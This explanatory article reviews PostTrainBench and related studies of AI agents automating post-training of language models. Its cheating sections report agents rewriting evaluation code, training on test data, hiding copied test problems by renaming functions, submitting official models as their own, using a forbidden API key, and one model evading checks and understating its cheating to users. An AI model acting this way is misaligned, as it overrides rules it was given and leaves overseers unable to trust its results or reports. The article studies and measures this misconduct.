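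| Programming | Exact | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Exact | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing | Judge | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Function calling and science account for 60% of the agent's total gain. The science result is less impressive than it looks. Random guesses in the right format would score 25%, which would close 60% of the gap, and Opus 4.6 closed 61%.

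Learning the format may explain most of the other gains too. When their prompts included worked examples, the base models did about as well as the agent's trained models, or better, on five of the seven benchmarks. The agent clearly beat this kind of prompting only on function calling. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50% would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers.

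### Whether exact scoring makes the difference

The table only partly supports the idea that agents can automate post-training when the score is exact. Opus 4.6 closed an average of 43% of the gap on the five exactly scored benchmarks and 18% on the two judged ones, but nearly all of that difference comes from function calling and science. On the other three exactly scored benchmarks it averaged 21%, and it did better on HealthBench, which is judged, than on programming and AIME, which are exactly scored.

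Percentages also make progress near zero look small. Raising the win rate on creative writing from 1.3% to 7.8% multiplied the odds of winning by more than six. On the log-odds scale that underlies Arena scores, the agent closed 36% of the gap on creative writing, 35% on AIME, 31% on school arithmetic and 28% on programming, so creative writing, the judged task, no longer looks worse than the others. The writing figure is rough, because 1.3% of 250 prompts is only about three wins per model.

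The difficulty of the tasks explains the results better. Function calling mostly requires a narrow skill, writing a command with exactly the right syntax and values, which a model can learn from a few hours of training on examples. AIME requires long chains of reasoning from very small models. It has only 30 questions, so the average gain of 3.3 points amounts to one more correct answer. On creative writing, the trained model has to beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which its maker has already fully post-trained.

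Short training is part of the explanation, since official post-training can take thousands of processor hours. But agents often didn't use all the time they had. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours, and Opus 4.5 made little progress after the fifth hour. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped within 10.

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning and with a simple check for the correct answer as the reward. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. No agent trained a reward model, and only Sonnet 4.6 tried direct preference optimisation, once, on creative writing.

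An exact score is most valuable as a reward in reinforcement learning, but the agents rarely used it that way. They used scores mainly to decide which data and settings to try next and which checkpoint to keep, and a judge's win rate can also guide those choices. The first results therefore can't show how much exact rewards would help. The agents also put little of the pressure on a judge that leads to overoptimisation, because none of them used a judge's verdicts as a reward.

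Agents beat the official versions in three cases, all on tests with exact scoring. On function calling, their best version of Gemma-3-4B scored 89%, compared with 67% for the official model, and their best version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84%. On science, an agent's version of Gemma scored 33%, compared with 31%. However, the official models also have to chat, write and refuse dangerous requests, while the agents' models each needed to do well on only one test.

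### Cheating

In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent rewrote the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded an official post-trained model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions, which forbid training on test data, fine-tuning any model other than the base model, or changing the evaluation script. They also added a contamination judge, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex that inspects the code from each run to decide whether test data went into training and whether the run used a forbidden model. The judge is instructed to count unclear overlaps with the test as violations. A flagged run receives the base model's score.

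The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of the agents added later. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorise them. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and, in one case, tried to hide this by adding a suffix to the function names. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train Qwen3-1.7B, then submitted the official version and admitted this in a code comment.

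Other cases are closer to carelessness or to ordinary engineering. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on a function-calling dataset that was labelled "train" but contained the test questions. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that included problems derived from the programming test, and also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to target those failures.

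Agents can also game benchmarks that are scored by a judge. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench evaluation files, extracted the themes and grading criteria, and wrote training data to match. Those criteria are the closest thing such a test has to an answer key, because they describe much of what the judge will look for.

Running a judge also requires access to another model, so the evaluation script came with an API key for OpenAI's models. Two and a half hours into a creative writing task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the key to make training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the agent's context by then.

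Opus 4.6 had both the highest overall score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues argue that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts and disguising them, which their results only partly support. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored only about 10% and were both flagged. Opus 4.6 also had more chances to be flagged than Kimi K2.5, because it attempted every pair three times and Kimi K2.5 only once. Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags were for programming, and the penalty probably lowered its result there.

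*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that capability alone explains cheating. Thirteen leading models worked on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one in 13.9% of cases. The rates varied sharply with how developers had post-trained the models. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. This fits the PostTrainBench runs in which agents followed the rules until their honest attempts had failed.

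*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended work) in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Prompts that stressed valid results reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had identified as invalid. The rate is probably lower in ordinary research, because nobody plants shortcuts there.

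### How well a judge can police the agents

The contamination judge in PostTrainBench reads the code an agent leaves behind. This worked well when an agent stated its intent in comments, as MiniMax M2.5 did when it described its plan to overfit, but it is less reliable against an agent that expects its code to be inspected.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute told models to aim for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than its predecessor to avoid checks it seemed to anticipate. In its private reasoning, it often described its strategy as cheating, but it played this down or left it out in its summary for the user. In a separate test of hidden misbehaviour, monitors that read the model's reasoning remained effective and were much more reliable than those that saw only its actions.

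METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI suggests the cause may be better instruction following and training for persistence. If so, the persistence that keeps an agent working through ten hours of failed experiments could also make it more likely to break the rules.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether research agents can locate a reward hack, and found that current agents don't do this well enough.

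### Results since March 2026

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about half a year later. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, Rank and colleagues reported 27.9% for the best agent.

The team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder, and by September version 1.2 had a separate judge for the use of outside models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official version 1.1 scores of 27.2% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 agent's score means it closed 60% of the average gap.

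In one project, researchers trained models to be better post-training agents. They turned datasets from research papers and an evaluation platform into 281 practice tasks, had leading models attempt them, and kept 324 good sessions as training examples. Fine-tuning on these sessions raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on PostTrainBench from 13.1% to 30.0%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4% in the same tests. The agents in these tests had written guidance and many datasets already downloaded, but a weaker processor, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the official ones.

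How the team chose those sessions is a warning for anyone who selects by score. One filter removed sessions with bad habits, such as repeatedly changing settings without looking at the model's mistakes. Another removed sessions whose final model had not improved. The team compared agents trained with one or both filters, using PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter test that reports the average share of the gap closed.

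| Sessions kept | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Good working habits only | 30.7% |
| Improved final score only | 26.1% |
| Both | 53.3% |

Selecting by score alone gave the worst agent. The study doesn't report repeated training runs, so the difference between the first two rows could be noise, but the advantage of using both filters is large.

PostTrainBench-Lite comes from OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6. It allows five hours and covers only function calling, school arithmetic, programming and AIME, leaving out both judged benchmarks. The agent trained with both filters closed 95% of the gap on function calling, 69% on school arithmetic, 49% on programming and none on AIME. All four have exact scores, so exact scoring alone doesn't make a task easy to automate.

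### What raises a judged score

The same project shows why agents can struggle to learn judged tasks. Gao and colleagues discarded practice tasks on which a model judge's repeated verdicts varied too much. They also discarded sessions without a measurable improvement, which removed most of the difficult mathematics. The trained agent was weak on both Arena-Hard and AIME. Although AIME is scored exactly, the agent had seen few successful attempts at it to learn from.

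Large gains on Arena-Hard often came from distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, but the practice sessions contained no examples of this. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher model in 10 of its 28 runs, six of them on HealthBench or Arena-Hard. In the official records for Claude Fable 5, distillation appears only on those two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it.

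A stronger chatbot's answer is the best available substitute for an answer key. PostTrainBench does not forbid using another model on the same computer as a teacher, but Gao and colleagues point out that doing so lets an agent raise its score with a fairly simple strategy.

It also makes the gain hard to interpret, because the small model may have learned little more than the teacher's style. Having a second judge or a few hundred people compare the answers would help settle this and cost little compared with building the benchmark.

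### Agents that use reinforcement learning

The agents in PostTrainBench mostly avoided reinforcement learning, so *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues) tested whether agents could make it work. Its six tasks range from training with fixed rules to training in which the model acts in an environment and learns from the results. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one agent raised its model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. The agent used supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning on fresh attempts at the game.

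On DeepSearchQA, which requires searching for information, the gain was 2.75 points, within the evaluation's noise. Results also depended heavily on the model running the agent. Replacing it while keeping the same tools changed the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

ALFWorld was the only task on which reinforcement learning during live play gave the best final result. Supervised methods otherwise dominated under the fixed budget, as they had in PostTrainBench. This suggests that exact feedback is most useful when the model succeeds often enough to learn from it. A model that never finishes a chore or never solves a competition problem scores zero on every attempt, which gives it no signal to learn from.

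### An agent that has to satisfy judges

Li and colleagues studied a target that depends much more on judgement than a writing score does. They asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build a benchmark of ten tasks for AI research agents and improve it over ten rounds. They wanted a test that current models fail, and the easiest way to make one is to write impossible tasks.

The team therefore required the agent to supply a working solution to each benchmark, and had model judges check whether the tasks were correct, feasible, useful and a valid measure of the intended ability. A new version became the starting point for the next round only if it passed these checks and was harder than the best one so far. The judges caught faults such as a set of evidence files that gave away the answers and a cited source that was a copy of a university's home page.

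The team also tested two other models, whose results the agent never saw, to check whether the tasks were hard only for the models used in the loop. The table shows the scores out of 100 on the best version, and lower scores mean a harder test. The two human-directed versions tested whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 (in the loop) | Nemotron (held out) | Claude Opus 5 (held out) |
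|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed plan and chosen sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Working from a detailed plan, the agent made the benchmark much harder for held-out models as well as the models it was working against, so the added difficulty was not limited to weaknesses specific to the latter. When it had no detailed plan, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored nearly perfectly. The comparison uses only ten tasks per benchmark and a single run without human direction, but the differences are large.

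The design has no independent check on benchmark quality. Muse Spark 1.1 built the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and served as all the quality judges, so a mistake about what makes a test valid could affect both the tasks and the judgments of their quality. The held-out models provide an independent check only on difficulty.
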